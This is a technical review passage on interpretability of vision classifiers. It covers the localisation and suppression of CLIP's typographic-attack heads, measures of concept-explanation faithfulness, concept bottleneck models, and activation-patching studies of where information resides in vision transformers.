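Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, draw random directions in the space of each head's output. Let $A_j$ be the CLS token's attention to token $j$, and $V_j$ the value of that token along one such direction. The head's output along the direction is $F = \sum_j A_j V_j$, and the effect of slightly raising the attention score $s_j$, before the softmax, is

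$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,(V_j - F)$$

With attention of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values of 4, 1 and 0, $F$ is 2.3 and the effects are 0.85, −0.39 and −0.46. More attention to the first token would raise the output, because its value is above the average. For each direction, the method averages the positive effects separately over patches with text and over the other patches. It then divides the text average by the sum of the two averages to get the text patches' share. It selects heads whose mean share is well above that of other heads in the same layer. The method needs images with text at known positions, but no class labels. The search uses 1,280 images and takes less than a minute on one graphics processor.

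Selecting heads doesn't seem to require random directions that match real concepts, although the paper explains the method by saying that a few of them happen to. If $b_j$ is the token's full value vector and $o$ the head's full output, the average positive effect over many random directions is proportional to $A_j\|b_j - o\|$. This quantity measures how strongly a patch influences the head, regardless of concept. The difference between the averages for text patches and other patches therefore mainly reflects how strongly each group influences the head. That would also explain why the results hardly changed when the researchers drew new random directions.

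In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) train a sparse dictionary in which every entry belongs to one head. They apply a similar text score to the entries, along with a Clarity Score that requires no added text. The Clarity Score is the average similarity, in CLIP's space, between the images that most activate an entry. An entry for Siamese cats scores high, while one for printed text scores low because it responds to product labels, book covers and watermarks that otherwise look different. An entry with no clear meaning could also score low, so the Clarity Score alone can't identify a text head.

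The table gives averages over five CLIP models. The first three datasets contain mostly photographs with words on notes, and the fourth contains images with words added in an image editor.

| Dataset | Random directions | Dictionary, text score | Dictionary, Clarity Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 55.1% → 71.7% | 55.1% → 70.8% | 55.1% → 69.9% |
| Disentangling | 51.3% → 78.7% | 45.6% → 75.8% | 45.6% → 82.4% |
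| PAINT | 54.8% → 74.7% | 55.1% → 71.6% | 55.1% → 70.9% |
| Edited ImageNet-100 | 57.7% → 77.0% | 57.7% → 76.7% | 57.7% → 75.3% |
| Ordinary ImageNet-100 | 81.5% → 81.0% | 81.5% → 81.1% | 81.5% → 80.5% |

Comparisons between the two papers on Disentangling are unreliable because the papers report different starting accuracies and the dataset has fewer than 200 images. Hufe and colleagues' own figures for the same models average 68.5% on RTA-100, which suggests the newer methods improve on Dyslexify only modestly there. The largest gain was 46.9 points, for ViT-H/14 on Disentangling with the Clarity Score.

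The averages also obscure a large drop in ViT-bigG/14, where suppressing the heads chosen by the Clarity Score lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 85.4% to 82.1%. Suppressing each of these heads only when its output was unusually large for the current image reduced the loss to 0.4 points, but average accuracy on RTA-100 was then 67.7%, compared with 69.9% when the heads were always suppressed.

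### Random heads as a control

Dyslexify does not report what happens when the same number of randomly chosen heads is disabled. The dictionary study makes a similar comparison for its own method. For each model, it suppressed 20 random sets of late-layer heads, each the same size as the set chosen by the Clarity Score. The figures are changes in percentage points.

| CLIP model | Attacked images: chosen heads | Random sets, average | Random sets, best | Ordinary images: chosen heads | Random sets, average |
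|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +18.6 | −5.1 | +11.8 | −0.4 | −11.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | +14.6 | −0.8 | +11.7 | −0.3 | −8.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | +23.3 | +7.9 | +16.5 | −0.5 | −4.3 |
| ViT-g/14 | +18.5 | +4.8 | +16.4 | −0.8 | −3.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | +12.8 | −3.7 | +12.6 | −3.3 | −8.9 |

The chosen heads gave higher accuracy than any of the 20 random sets in every model, though the margin was only 0.2 points in the largest model. Some random sets also improved accuracy by more than 16 points. On ordinary images, the chosen heads did much less harm than the random sets did on average.

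Suppressing particular heads in CLIP makes it answer with the printed word less often and restores the object's name, while mostly leaving ordinary recognition intact. This supports the claim that CLIP's answer depends on those heads, which a probe that detects the printed word with 99% accuracy would not have justified. With the random-direction method, the share of RTA-100 images that CLIP labelled with the printed word fell from 38% to 17% on average. CLIP still labelled 17% with the printed word, so the word must also influence the answer through routes other than the chosen heads.

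### What the heads respond to

These heads seem to respond to the appearance of writing, whether or not it is readable, so "printed words" may still be the wrong name for what they detect. In the dictionary study, replacing real words with scrambled letter shapes produced almost the same ranking of heads in ViT-B/16 (a correlation of 0.98) and a similar one in ViT-H/14 (0.79).

In ViT-B/16, ranking the heads with a blank border predicted the effect of suppressing each one about as well as ranking them with real text. Some of the model's supposed text heads may just attend to the edges of images, where the scoring method places the text. In ViT-H/14, overlays without writing predicted the effects much less well, so the text-head label is better supported there.

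The label can also be correct when the selected heads have little effect on the model's answers. The researchers applied the method to the vision components of three systems that answer questions about images. These components pass patch tokens to a language model, so the intervention set the selected heads' outputs to zero for every token. In InternVL3.5 8B, one dictionary entry responded clearly to lettering on typewriter keys, keyboards and stamped metal. But disabling the selected heads only changed the number of correct answers on the easiest attacked questions from 2,022 to 2,019 out of 3,166. In Qwen3-VL 8B, the same procedure raised the number from 2,349 to 2,416. In Gemma-3 12B, it raised accuracy on those questions from 50.7% to 51.7%, but disabling random heads raised it to 51.8%.

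Even in CLIP, these experiments disable whole heads, which may carry other information besides the text. They also test whether the heads are necessary for the error more directly than whether they are sufficient. To test sufficiency directly, one could copy the selected heads' outputs from a run on a photograph with a printed word into a run on the same photograph without it. If CLIP then predicted the word, those outputs would be enough to cause the error. Copying only their component along the decoded text direction would show whether that direction is responsible.

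## Checking whether the whole list of concepts accounts for the prediction

Editing reeds out of the CLS token can show that the "heron" logit depends on reeds. But an explanation usually lists several concepts and implies that together they account for the prediction. Each concept could pass its own test even if the whole list explains only a small part of the logit. To check the list, researchers use a simple model, called a surrogate, to predict the original model's output from the listed concepts alone. The closer the surrogate's output is to the original model's, the more of the prediction the list accounts for.

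### A list that gets only the top class right

Suppose an explanation of the final CLS token lists two concepts, reeds and water, for a photograph of a heron at sunset. Each concept has strength 1 and a weight for every class. For each class, the surrogate multiplies each concept's strength by its weight and adds the products. The model also uses the pink light, which the list leaves out. The pink light raises the flamingo logit by 2, lowers the otter logit by 2 and doesn't affect the heron logit.

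| Class | From reeds | From water | Surrogate logit | Model logit | Surrogate probability | Model probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 59% | 59% |
| Flamingo | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5% | 36% |
| Otter | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 36% | 5% |

The surrogate matches the model's top class and that class's logit and probability. But the list of concepts doesn't show that "flamingo" was close to being the top class, and would have been if the pink signal had been just over 25% stronger. Checking only the top class would miss this error, so the comparison has to cover all the class scores.

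Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, propose a measure of this kind, called SURF. Write $z_{c,k}$ for the strength of concept $k$ from the list for class $c$, and $\alpha_{c,k}$ for the importance that the explanation assigns to it. The surrogate's logit is

$$\hat s_c = \sum_k \alpha_{c,k}\, z_{c,k}$$

With $C$ classes, and with $p_c$ and $\hat p_c$ for the probabilities of the model and the surrogate, the two errors for one image are

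$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c |s_c - \hat s_c|, \qquad \text{EMD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |p_c - \hat p_c|$$

MAE and EMD (earth mover's distance) are both zero for a perfect match, and EMD cannot exceed 1. In the heron example, MAE is 4/3 = 1.33 and EMD is 0.31. Kumar and Ahuja report both because each has a weakness. EMD compares probabilities, which mostly reflect the leading classes. MAE averages over logits, so it gives every unimportant class as much weight as the top one, and its scale differs between models.

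### Scores that don't depend on the explanation

SURF's surrogate is deliberately simple because it represents the reasoning a reader must do to get from the listed concepts to the prediction. Kumar and Ahuja object that earlier surrogates did much more than this. ICE, a method that discovers concepts automatically, rebuilds the internal vector from its concepts and passes it through the model's own head. ConceptSHAP, another such method, trains a million-parameter network to do the rebuilding. Neither check uses the importance weights the reader sees, so wrong weights can't lower the score. Both checks also cover only the predicted or correct class.

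To compare the measures, Kumar and Ahuja made explanations whose relative quality they knew in advance. They used a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, fine-tuned on the 101 object categories of Caltech-101. The perfect explanation uses the rows of the classifier's class matrix as concepts and their lengths as importances. The others replace either the importances alone or both the concepts and the importances with random values.

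| Explanation | ICE's check, same top class | ConceptSHAP's check, same top class | SURF, same top class | SURF, EMD | SURF, MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 9.0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Random importances | 100% | 9.0% | 97.5% | 0.862 | 2.70 |
| Everything random | 3.3% | 97.6% | 1.3% | 0.883 | 3.17 |

ICE's check gives random importances a perfect score, and ConceptSHAP's rates a meaningless explanation far above a perfect one. Only SURF's errors rise at each step. The middle row also shows the problem from the heron example in a real network. The surrogate picks the same class as the network 97.5% of the time but gets most of the probabilities wrong.

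SURF was certain to pass the test in the first row because its formula has the same form as the final linear layer. Its EMD barely differs between the two random explanations, so MAE does more to distinguish them. The perfect explanation amounts to "heron, because the token points in the heron direction", which is faithful but explains nothing. A low error is therefore useful only if the concepts are also informative.

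### How leading methods score

Kumar and Ahuja then scored seven concept-discovery methods, allowing five concepts per output (or five groups of directions, for two of the methods). These are the results for ResNet-50. The rank correlation measures how closely the surrogate's ordering of all classes matches the model's, where 1 means the orders are identical.

| Method | Same top class | Rank correlation | EMD | MAE |
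|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.366 | 0.195 | 1.04 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.149 | 0.384 | 1.97 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.145 | 0.426 | 2.60 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.093 | 0.628 | 3.33 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.068 | 0.878 | 3.19 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.005 | 0.882 | 3.28 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.002 | 0.932 | 3.40 |

Four methods reproduce the top class almost every time, yet their EMD ranges from 0.195 to 0.628. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven is faithful. One reason they give is that most methods learn each class's concepts only from images of that class. The "flamingo" concepts, for example, are never fitted to images of herons, so they can give a heron almost any flamingo score. Some methods also keep a leftover term that makes the numbers add up but nobody can show to a user.

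Part of the error may arise because SURF multiplies concept strengths by their importances, while CRAFT's importances measure sensitivity and were not designed as multipliers. But a single wrong scale can't explain all of the error, because rescaling all the logits by the same factor would leave their order unchanged, and the rank correlations are also low.

The only vision transformer in the benchmark estimates people's ages from photographs. The autoencoder's surrogate differed from the model's estimate by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years. ICE and CRAFT have no scores for this model because they require non-negative activations, which vision transformers don't have, and the other methods didn't fit the task or the architecture. Because the model has only one output, this test also can't show whether a list of concepts accounts for all the scores of a classifier with many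 classes.

Listing more concepts does not reliably help. On ResNet-50, four methods barely improved or got worse as the number of concepts grew, and the autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. SURF applies only to the final layer, where a linear head follows. For a dictionary trained on the final CLS token, the surrogate's error for a class is the part of that class's logit that comes from the reconstruction error.

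### Insertion and deletion

Insertion and deletion scores test a list by changing which concepts the internal vector contains. For insertion, a researcher starts with no concepts, adds them back in order of claimed importance and records how quickly the prediction recovers. This tests whether the top concepts are sufficient for the prediction. For deletion, the researcher starts with all the concepts and removes them in the same order to test whether the top ones are necessary.

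Suppose three concepts contribute 3, 2 and 1 to a logit of 6. Deleting them in that order gives logits of 6, 3, 1 and 0, an average of 2.5. Deleting them in reverse gives 6, 5, 3 and 0, an average of 3.5. A good ranking puts the largest contributions first, so its score should be low if the score measures what remains and high if it measures what was lost. Papers use the name "deletion" for both conventions, so a value such as 0.02 can be very good or very bad depending on the convention.

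These scores mainly measure whether the concepts are ranked in the right order. Suppose the listed concepts contribute 3, 2 and 1 units to the logit, and another 10 units come from outside the list and don't change as concepts are deleted. Deleting the concepts in that order would still give the best possible curve, although the list would explain only 6 of the 16 units.

Kumar and Ahuja go too far in rejecting deletion scores altogether, although the problems with these scores are serious. Like edits to single concepts, deletions can be incomplete, affect other concepts or produce unrealistic vectors. Kumar and Ahuja cite work in which researchers hid a model's reliance on undesirable features by changing its behaviour only on unrealistic inputs. But a surrogate only observes the model, so it can't replace an intervention, and random deletions can serve as a control.

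### Concepts from patches in a model that reads the CLS token

Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, tried to give concepts their names before fitting them to the model. For each class, a language model proposes 25 phrases, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. CLIP then scores each phrase at each place in the image, with a small red circle drawn on the image to mark the place. With these scores fixed in a matrix $S$, the method learns one direction per phrase, the columns of $W$, so that together they rebuild the classifier's activations $A$:

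$$\min_{W \ge 0}\; \frac{1}{2}\,\|A - S W^\top\|^2$$

The table gives results over 500 ImageNet classes. Higher is better in every column, including deletion, which here measures how much the prediction degrades. The middle row replaces CLIP's fixed scores with learned, unnamed ones.

| Model | Same top class after reconstruction | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34, named concepts | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
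| ResNet34, unnamed concepts | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| ViT-B/16, named concepts | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Akash and colleagues applied the method to the vision transformer's patch tokens just before the last block, then ran that block, the final normalisation and the head as usual. Removing the concepts had almost no effect on the prediction. They explain that the head uses the CLS token, which already carries information from the original run and which their method does not alter. The patch tokens can change the CLS token only through the last block's attention step. They therefore caution against comparing the 0.02 with the figures for convolutional networks.

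The intact CLS token also undermines the two high scores. If the model keeps its answer when the concepts are removed, it would probably have given that answer before they were inserted, so an insertion score of 0.98 is not evidence that the concepts are sufficient. The same applies to the reconstruction accuracy, which measures agreement on the top class, not how closely the method rebuilt the tokens. The match was probably not close, because $S$ and $W$ contain no negative numbers and their product can't reproduce the negative values in a transformer's tokens. Akash and colleagues describe running the method on these tokens without modification.

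The maps were also poor on ViT-B/16. On convolutional networks, they usually highlighted the right part of the object for each named concept. On ViT-B/16, "cold blooded" highlighted the rock and water around a crocodile, "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head and outline, and "playful cubs" covered the entire picture of a bear. A few colour concepts did better, such as "yellow peel" on a banana. A likely cause of the poor maps is that patch tokens mix information from the whole image. Protecting the CLS token can't be the cause, because the maps don't depend on the head.

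Akash and colleagues call this a negative result and suggest working instead with the attention pathway into the CLS token, along with a deletion test designed for that pathway. A natural first step would be to split the token into contributions from individual patches, as Gandelsman and colleagues did for CLIP.

### When another model supplies the concept labels

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model avoids the surrogate problem by predicting only from named concepts. It keeps a trained network up to its final vector, adds a map from that vector to concept scores and trains a new classifier on the scores. This classifier replaces the original head, so its weights explain the new model and not the original one. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the concept map is faithful, meaning that its scores match the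 true concepts on the task's images. This definition does not cover what the original model's prediction depends on.

High accuracy can't settle this. Suppose the frozen vector has two numbers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and the "concepts" are the arbitrary mixtures $c_1 = y_1 + y_2$ and $c_2 = y_1 - y_2$. The new classifier can recover the original numbers,

$$y_1 = \frac{c_1 + c_2}{2}, \qquad y_2 = \frac{c_1 - c_2}{2}$$

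so it loses nothing even if someone names the mixtures "reeds" and "water". Schmalwasser and colleagues prove a more general version: if the vectors vary along only $m$ directions, $m$ random concepts are almost always enough. On CIFAR-100, bottlenecks with meaningful concept sets were only marginally more accurate than bottlenecks with the same number of random ones.

Because few datasets come with concept labels, developers often let another model, such as CLIP, supply them. Let $c$ be the true label, $\tilde c$ the supplied one and $\pi(y)$ the score of a linear map. Training with squared error on the supplied labels stops where $\mathbb{E}[(\pi(y) - \tilde c)\,y] = 0$. At that point, the same expression with the true labels is

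$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\pi(y) - c)\,y\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c - c)\,y\big]$$

If the right-hand side is zero, training on the true labels would have given an equally good map. So the supplied labels must either be accurate or contain errors unrelated to the vector. If CLIP applies the label "reeds" to every image that contains water, its errors correlate with something the vector represents, and the map learns to detect water.

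Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on Elements, a set of artificial images with known shapes, colours and textures. The last column replaces the trained classifier with the correct fixed rule for mapping concepts to classes, which can't compensate for wrong concept scores. Guessing would give about 3%.

| Source of the labels | Concept accuracy | Accuracy, trained classifier | Accuracy, fixed rule |
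|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Random labeling errors did little harm. They are not strictly unrelated to the vector, because the direction of each error depends on whether the concept is present. But with a quarter of the labels flipped, the average label is still 0.75 where the concept is present and 0.25 where it is absent, so a threshold halfway between separates the two.

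Labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector, led to nearly useless concepts despite 85% concept accuracy. The detector often failed to find concepts in these drawings. Since most concepts are absent from any one image, a map that rarely marks a concept as present can still be right most of the time. Schmalwasser and colleagues also suggest ranking labelling models by how strongly their errors correlate with the activations. Grounding DINO ranks first because its correlation is lowest (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), so this ranking alone is a poor guide. The amount of error matters too, and measuring it requires some true labels.

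A concept map can also fail when it is trained on correct labels for a different kind of image. A map trained on correctly labelled abstract patterns was 98% accurate on the patterns and 77% on the task images, and the fixed rule then reached only 21% accuracy. Schmalwasser and colleagues found a warning sign that requires no concept labels from the task. They trained a classifier to distinguish the two sets of images using their activations, and the more easily it did so, the worse the concept map transferred (a correlation above 0.9).

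### Models whose concept contributions add up exactly

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, build the sum into the model. They start with B-cos networks, which have no bias terms and whose layers act on each input as a linear map with weights specific to that input. For a weight vector $w$ of length one, a common form of the layer computes

$$f(x) = (w \cdot x)\,|\cos(w, x)|$$

With $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (4, 3)$, the product is 4.8 and the cosine is 0.96, so the output is 4.61, and each of the two inputs contributes exactly half. A chain of such layers has the same property. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues insert a sparse autoencoder without biases into the network and pass on only its reconstruction, so no leftover term can reach the output. If $U_{i,k}$ is the strength of concept $k$ at position $i$, each logit is

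$$s_c = \sum_k \sum_i \tilde W_{c,i,k}(U)\,U_{i,k}$$

where the weights $\tilde W$ depend on the image. The inner sum is the contribution of concept $k$, and the contributions add up to the logit for every class, not only the top one.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested the design in two convolutional networks and a small vision transformer. The design lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3% compared with the same B-cos networks without the autoencoder. That figure doesn't include any accuracy lost by using a B-cos network instead of an ordinary one. The guarantee applies only to the new model, so the design can't explain a classifier already in use.

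Even when the contributions sum exactly to the output, they don't show how the output would change if a concept were removed. If the second input in the example falls from 3 to 0, the product becomes 2.4 and the cosine 0.6, so the output drops by 3.17 to 1.44. The second input contributed only 2.30, but removing it also changed the weight on the first. Contributions therefore also need to be checked by deleting concepts. In the two convolutional networks, deleting concepts in order of contribution lowered the predicted logit faster than deleting them in the orders given by two established ranking methods. A faster drop indicates a better ranking.

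In the same test, a few concepts were active in every image, and removing them sharply reduced accuracy in earlier layers. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues think these concepts represent the average features of the dataset. They can account for a sizable share of the logit without explaining why a particular image got its label. The ranking by contribution still did better when the researchers kept these concepts in place.

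The sum also doesn't determine which concepts to list, because the dictionary varies with the sparsity setting (stability scores were 0.70 and 0.76 in the two layers tested) and each version gives its own exact sum.

A tool names the concepts last, by matching each concept's activity across images with that of common English words in CLIP. For an image of basketball that the model labelled "volleyball", the tool suggested "balls" and "jerseys" for two of the concepts behind the mistake, which fits the highlighted regions. For a concept that responded to players' limbs, the best of its top three suggestions was "flexible". That concept's contribution to the logit is exact, but a reader who saw only the word "flexible" would misunderstand what the model had used.

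## Cases where what is decoded and what decides come apart

Researchers have documented several image classifiers whose predictions depend on something other than what a decoding finds. The clearest case is a small vision transformer that counts shapes. Its images are so simple that the researchers could compare the information decoded from each token with that token's effect on the prediction.

### A model that counts black shapes

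Huang and Chang fine-tuned a 12-layer ViT-B/32, pretrained on ImageNet, to count from one to ten shapes in an image. The shapes are black squares that fill one patch and black rectangles that fill three, so every patch is entirely black or entirely empty. The dataset has 100 images for each count, three quarters of them for training. The fine-tuned model counted correctly in every training and test image.

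They trained linear probes at each layer on patches with a shape, empty patches and the CLS token to find out where the count could be decoded. They used activation patching to find out which tokens the answer depended on. In the main pair of images, one shows a square and a rectangle, for which the model answers "2", and the other shows only the square, for which it answers "1". They copied tokens from the model's run on one image into its run on the other, one layer at a time and in both directions, and recorded the difference between the logits for "2" and "1".

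Copying the rectangle's patches adds or erases a shape. Copying the square's patch should change nothing, since both images contain the square.

| Token | Layers | Probe accuracy for the count | Effect of copying the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle's patches | Early | Low | The answer changes |
| Square's patch | Middle | Rising, still imprecise | The answer changes to the other image's count |
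| Patches with shapes | Final | Above 90% | None |
| CLS | Middle | Rises sharply to above 90% | The answer stays the same |
| CLS | Final | At least as high | The answer changes to the other image's count |

The paper plots the CLS token results by layer, but in the text it identifies the layers only as "middle" and "final". The results with layer numbers come from further image pairs with three or four shapes, with layers counted from 0 to 11. In one pair, copying the shared rectangle from an image with four shapes changed the answer from 1 to 2 at layers 6 to 8 but left it at 1 at layers 9 to 11. In another, copying two squares still worked at layer 9. If the CLS token takes over when the patches stop affecting the answer, it does so at about layer 9 or 10, but this is inferred from the patches rather than measured on the CLS token.

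The architecture guarantees part of the result for patches. No attention step remains after layer 11, so a patch token can't affect the answer, whatever it contains. The result is informative for layers 9 and 10, where the CLS token could still have collected information from the patches.

### Why a decodable CLS token may not change the answer

A probe can succeed at a layer where patching fails. Suppose, for example, that the head separates "2" from "1" along a single direction, with positive values meaning "2".

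| Run | Value after layer 6 | Added by later layers | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two shapes | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| One shape | −1 | −5 | −6 |
| One shape, CLS token copied from the first run | 1 | −5 | −4 |

A probe after layer 6 can distinguish 1 from −1 every time, but copying the token at that point only moves the final value from −6 to −4, so the model still answers "1". After layer 10, the token already holds 5 of its 6 units, so copying it then makes the final value 5 − 1 = 4 and changes the answer.

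Huang and Chang suggest, as a preliminary explanation of this kind, that attention in the middle layers may still be adding new information from the patches to the CLS token, so a change to the token there has less influence. Chatzoudis and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why their transcoders could replace CLIP's MLPs for the CLS token with so little loss: the token draws on many layers, so an error at any one of them matters less.

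On this account, later additions outweigh the count in the middle layers, but the model still uses it. Later layers might instead ignore the count altogether. The answer stays at "1" in both cases, but in the example the final value moves by 2 out of a possible 12 in the first case and not at all in the second. Reporting the share of the logit difference that a copy recovers would therefore be more informative than reporting whether the answer changed.

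A more direct test would copy the CLS token and also block its attention to the patches in all later layers. If the answer then matched the count in the copied token, that would show the model can use that information. Both original runs would need the same blocking for comparison, since blocking alone could disrupt the model.

The findings about layers in the counting model don't generalize to other classifiers. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) trained probes for ImageNet classes on the tokens of CLIP ViT-L/14. The CLS token held less class information than the average ordinary patch token in the middle layers, and held more only in the final layers.

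### Tokens that change the answer but barely reveal the count

The opposite mismatch is harder to explain. In the middle layers, copying the square's patch changed the answer even though both images contain the square. The patch's token must therefore carry information about the rest of the image, but the probes recovered little of the count from it.

Whatever it carries is imprecise. When the source image had four shapes and the target had only the rectangle, copying the rectangle and one square gave an answer of 3 at layers 6 and 7, 2 at layer 8, and 1 from layer 9 on. Copying the rectangle and two squares never gave 4. Huang and Chang tested 20 pairs and report that the general pattern held.

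The probes may also have missed information that the tokens contained. First, they had to choose among ten counts, while the main patching experiment compared only two. A token could contain enough information to tell one shape from two but not seven from eight. Second, each probe was trained on about 750 tokens of 768 numbers each. With so few examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, so poor accuracy on new images may reflect a shortage of data. Third, each probe received one token per image, while attention can combine them all. If each token with a shape holds only a small, noisy part of the count, a probe can't recover the count from a single token.

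"Not decodable" therefore means not decodable by the probe someone tried. A probe that only has to distinguish images with one shape from images with two would test the first explanation, training on more images would test the second, and a probe that receives all the shape tokens together would test the third. Patching copies the whole token, including any information besides the count, so the patching results don't prove that the count itself changed the answer.

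### A cue that its own patches no longer control

Outside this artificial task, a cue's effect can stop depending on the patches that show the cue. In the preprint *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) measure how long editing those patches can still undo the effect.

Wang and Lu use pairs of images with and without a cue. For Waterbirds, they keep the bird and replace a land background with a water background, or the reverse. UrbanCars contains images of urban and country cars with two spurious cues, the background and an additional object. Each cue matches the type of car in 95% of training images. They remove one cue at a time and keep only the pairs in which this lowers the predicted class's logit by at least 0.5.

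They run both images through the model. At layer $\ell$, they replace the tokens of the patches that show the cue with the tokens from the cue-free run, then let the remaining layers finish. Write $s$ for the predicted class's original logit, $s^-$ for its logit on the cue-free image and $s_\ell$ for its logit after the replacement. The withdrawability of the cue is

$$W_\ell = \frac{s - s_\ell}{s - s^-}$$

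If $s = 8$ and $s^- = 4$, a replacement that lowers the logit to 4.4 gives $W_\ell = 0.9$, so it undoes nearly all of the cue's effect. A replacement that lowers the logit only to 7.6 gives $W_\ell = 0.1$.

The second measure, locality, describes where the two runs differ. If $a_\ell(u)$ is the length of the difference between the two versions of token $u$, then

$$L_\ell = \frac{\sum_{u \,\in\, \text{cue}} a_\ell(u)}{\sum_{\text{all } u} a_\ell(u)}$$

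The CLS token counts towards the total but never as part of the cue, and the procedure never replaces it.

Wang and Lu count a cue as locked in from the first of three consecutive layers where $W_\ell$ is 0.2 or lower. Depth in the table runs from 0 for the patch embedding to 1 for the last block.

| Dataset | Model | Pairs with lock-in | Median depth of lock-in | Locality fell first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
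| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 93.1% | 0.57 | 88.5% |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 0.61 | 84.7% |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 89.4% | 0.62 | 82.9% |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 0.66 | 79.6% |

In the 12-block vision transformer, both medians correspond to about block 7. On Waterbirds, the middle half of the pairs locked in between blocks 6 and 8. The last column covers only pairs in which both measures fell. In most of these pairs, the difference between the runs spread beyond the cue's patches before those patches stopped determining the prediction.

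In the preprint's subtitle, *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*, "removed" means removed partway through the network from the patches where the cue started. Removing the cue from the image itself always removes its effect, because the denominator of $W_\ell$ measures exactly that. A researcher who decodes "water" from the background patches after block 10, edits those patches and sees no change could therefore wrongly conclude that the model ignored the water.

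### Has the cue moved into the classification token?

A simple explanation for lock-in is that the CLS token has already collected the cue by block 7. The procedure never replaces the CLS token, so this early collection alone would produce the pattern.

The standard design guarantees some loss of control. Its head receives only the CLS token, so the patches can't affect the logits after block 12, and $W_{12} = 0$. The pair then needs low withdrawability at only two other blocks, 10 and 11, to count as locked in. The high lock-in rates are therefore less informative than the depth at which lock-in begins.

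ResNet-50 has no CLS token, but its cues locked in nearly as often, so a cue's influence can also spread to other parts of the image. When Wang and Lu enlarged the replaced area, lock-in started later, which suggests that neighbouring positions held some of that influence. The depth of lock-in was similar for two replacement backgrounds, with a rank correlation of 0.79 over 2,312 pairs, so it doesn't depend only on the choice of background.

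None of this separates the CLS token from the other patches in the vision transformer. The preprint establishes that the cue's own patches lose control, but not which tokens gain it. Replacing the CLS token as well would help to settle this. Suppose the background adds 4 to a logit, and that after block 8 this effect comes from three places, whose contributions simply add up:

| | If the cue is mostly in the CLS token | If the cue is mostly in the bird's patches |
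|---|---|---|
| Effect through the CLS token | 3 | 0.5 |
| Effect through the bird's patches | 0.5 | 3 |
| Effect through the background patches | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $W$, replacing the background patches | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| $W$, replacing the background patches and the CLS token | 0.875 | 0.25 |

The preprint's measurement gives 0.125 in both cases, so both count as locked in. Only the last row tells them apart.

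Wang and Lu also trained a module that reconstructs patches without the cue, and tried it at every layer. On Waterbirds with ViT-B/16, worst-group accuracy was 95.0% with the best layer before lock-in and 86.4% with the best layer after it. They chose these layers for each image using the correct answer, so a user couldn't reach these figures. The difference supports correcting a cue early, but it would arise no matter where the cue had moved.

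The Waterbirds results need independent confirmation. If the background covers 160 of the 196 patches, nearly all of the difference between the runs is in those patches at first. For locality to fall by half, which is Wang and Lu's criterion, the 36 bird patches and the CLS token would together have to differ as much as the background patches. Each would have to differ, on average, more than four times as much as a background patch, even though the bird is the same in both images and the background is completely different. That is possible but would be surprising. The preprint also gives the correction module's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 85.4% in one test with accurate masks and as 93.1% to 94.5% in another.

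### Background patches that resemble the whole image

Information can also move the other way, from the object into the background. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) measured the cosine similarity between each final patch token and the CLS token. In a ViT trained on ImageNet, the most similar patch lay inside the box around the object in only 42.7% of images. In a ResNet, where the average over all positions replaces the CLS token, the figure was 68.4%.

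Deleting patches from the image indicates that the vision transformer does not classify by background, although a map of these similarities would suggest that it does. When the researchers deleted up to 70% of the patches, starting with those most similar to the CLS token, accuracy did not fall, and at some deletion levels it rose slightly. When they started with the least similar patches, accuracy fell by up to 60%.

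This is probably because background patches pick up information about the object through attention. When Shi and colleagues restricted attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller model, the most similar patch fell inside the box in 59.8% of images instead of 50.1%, but accuracy dropped from 72.3% to 63.9%.

They describe the background as a shortcut that the model relies on, but their deletion test shows only that the model doesn't need what those patches depict. The model may still use the tokens at those positions to hold information about the object. The test can't rule this out, because when a patch is deleted from the image, the model can store that information elsewhere. Replacing the tokens inside the network would test this. A patch's similarity to the CLS token also doesn't measure its influence on that token, and the inverted patch maps described earlier show that a patch's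 score can mislead for reasons unrelated to movement.

*UniRefiner* (2026) distinguishes three ways a patch token can fail to represent its own location. Some tokens stay nearly the same across unrelated images, some hold information about the whole scene, and some are dominated by more informative neighbours. The paper reports all three across CLIP, DINOv2 and three other model families.

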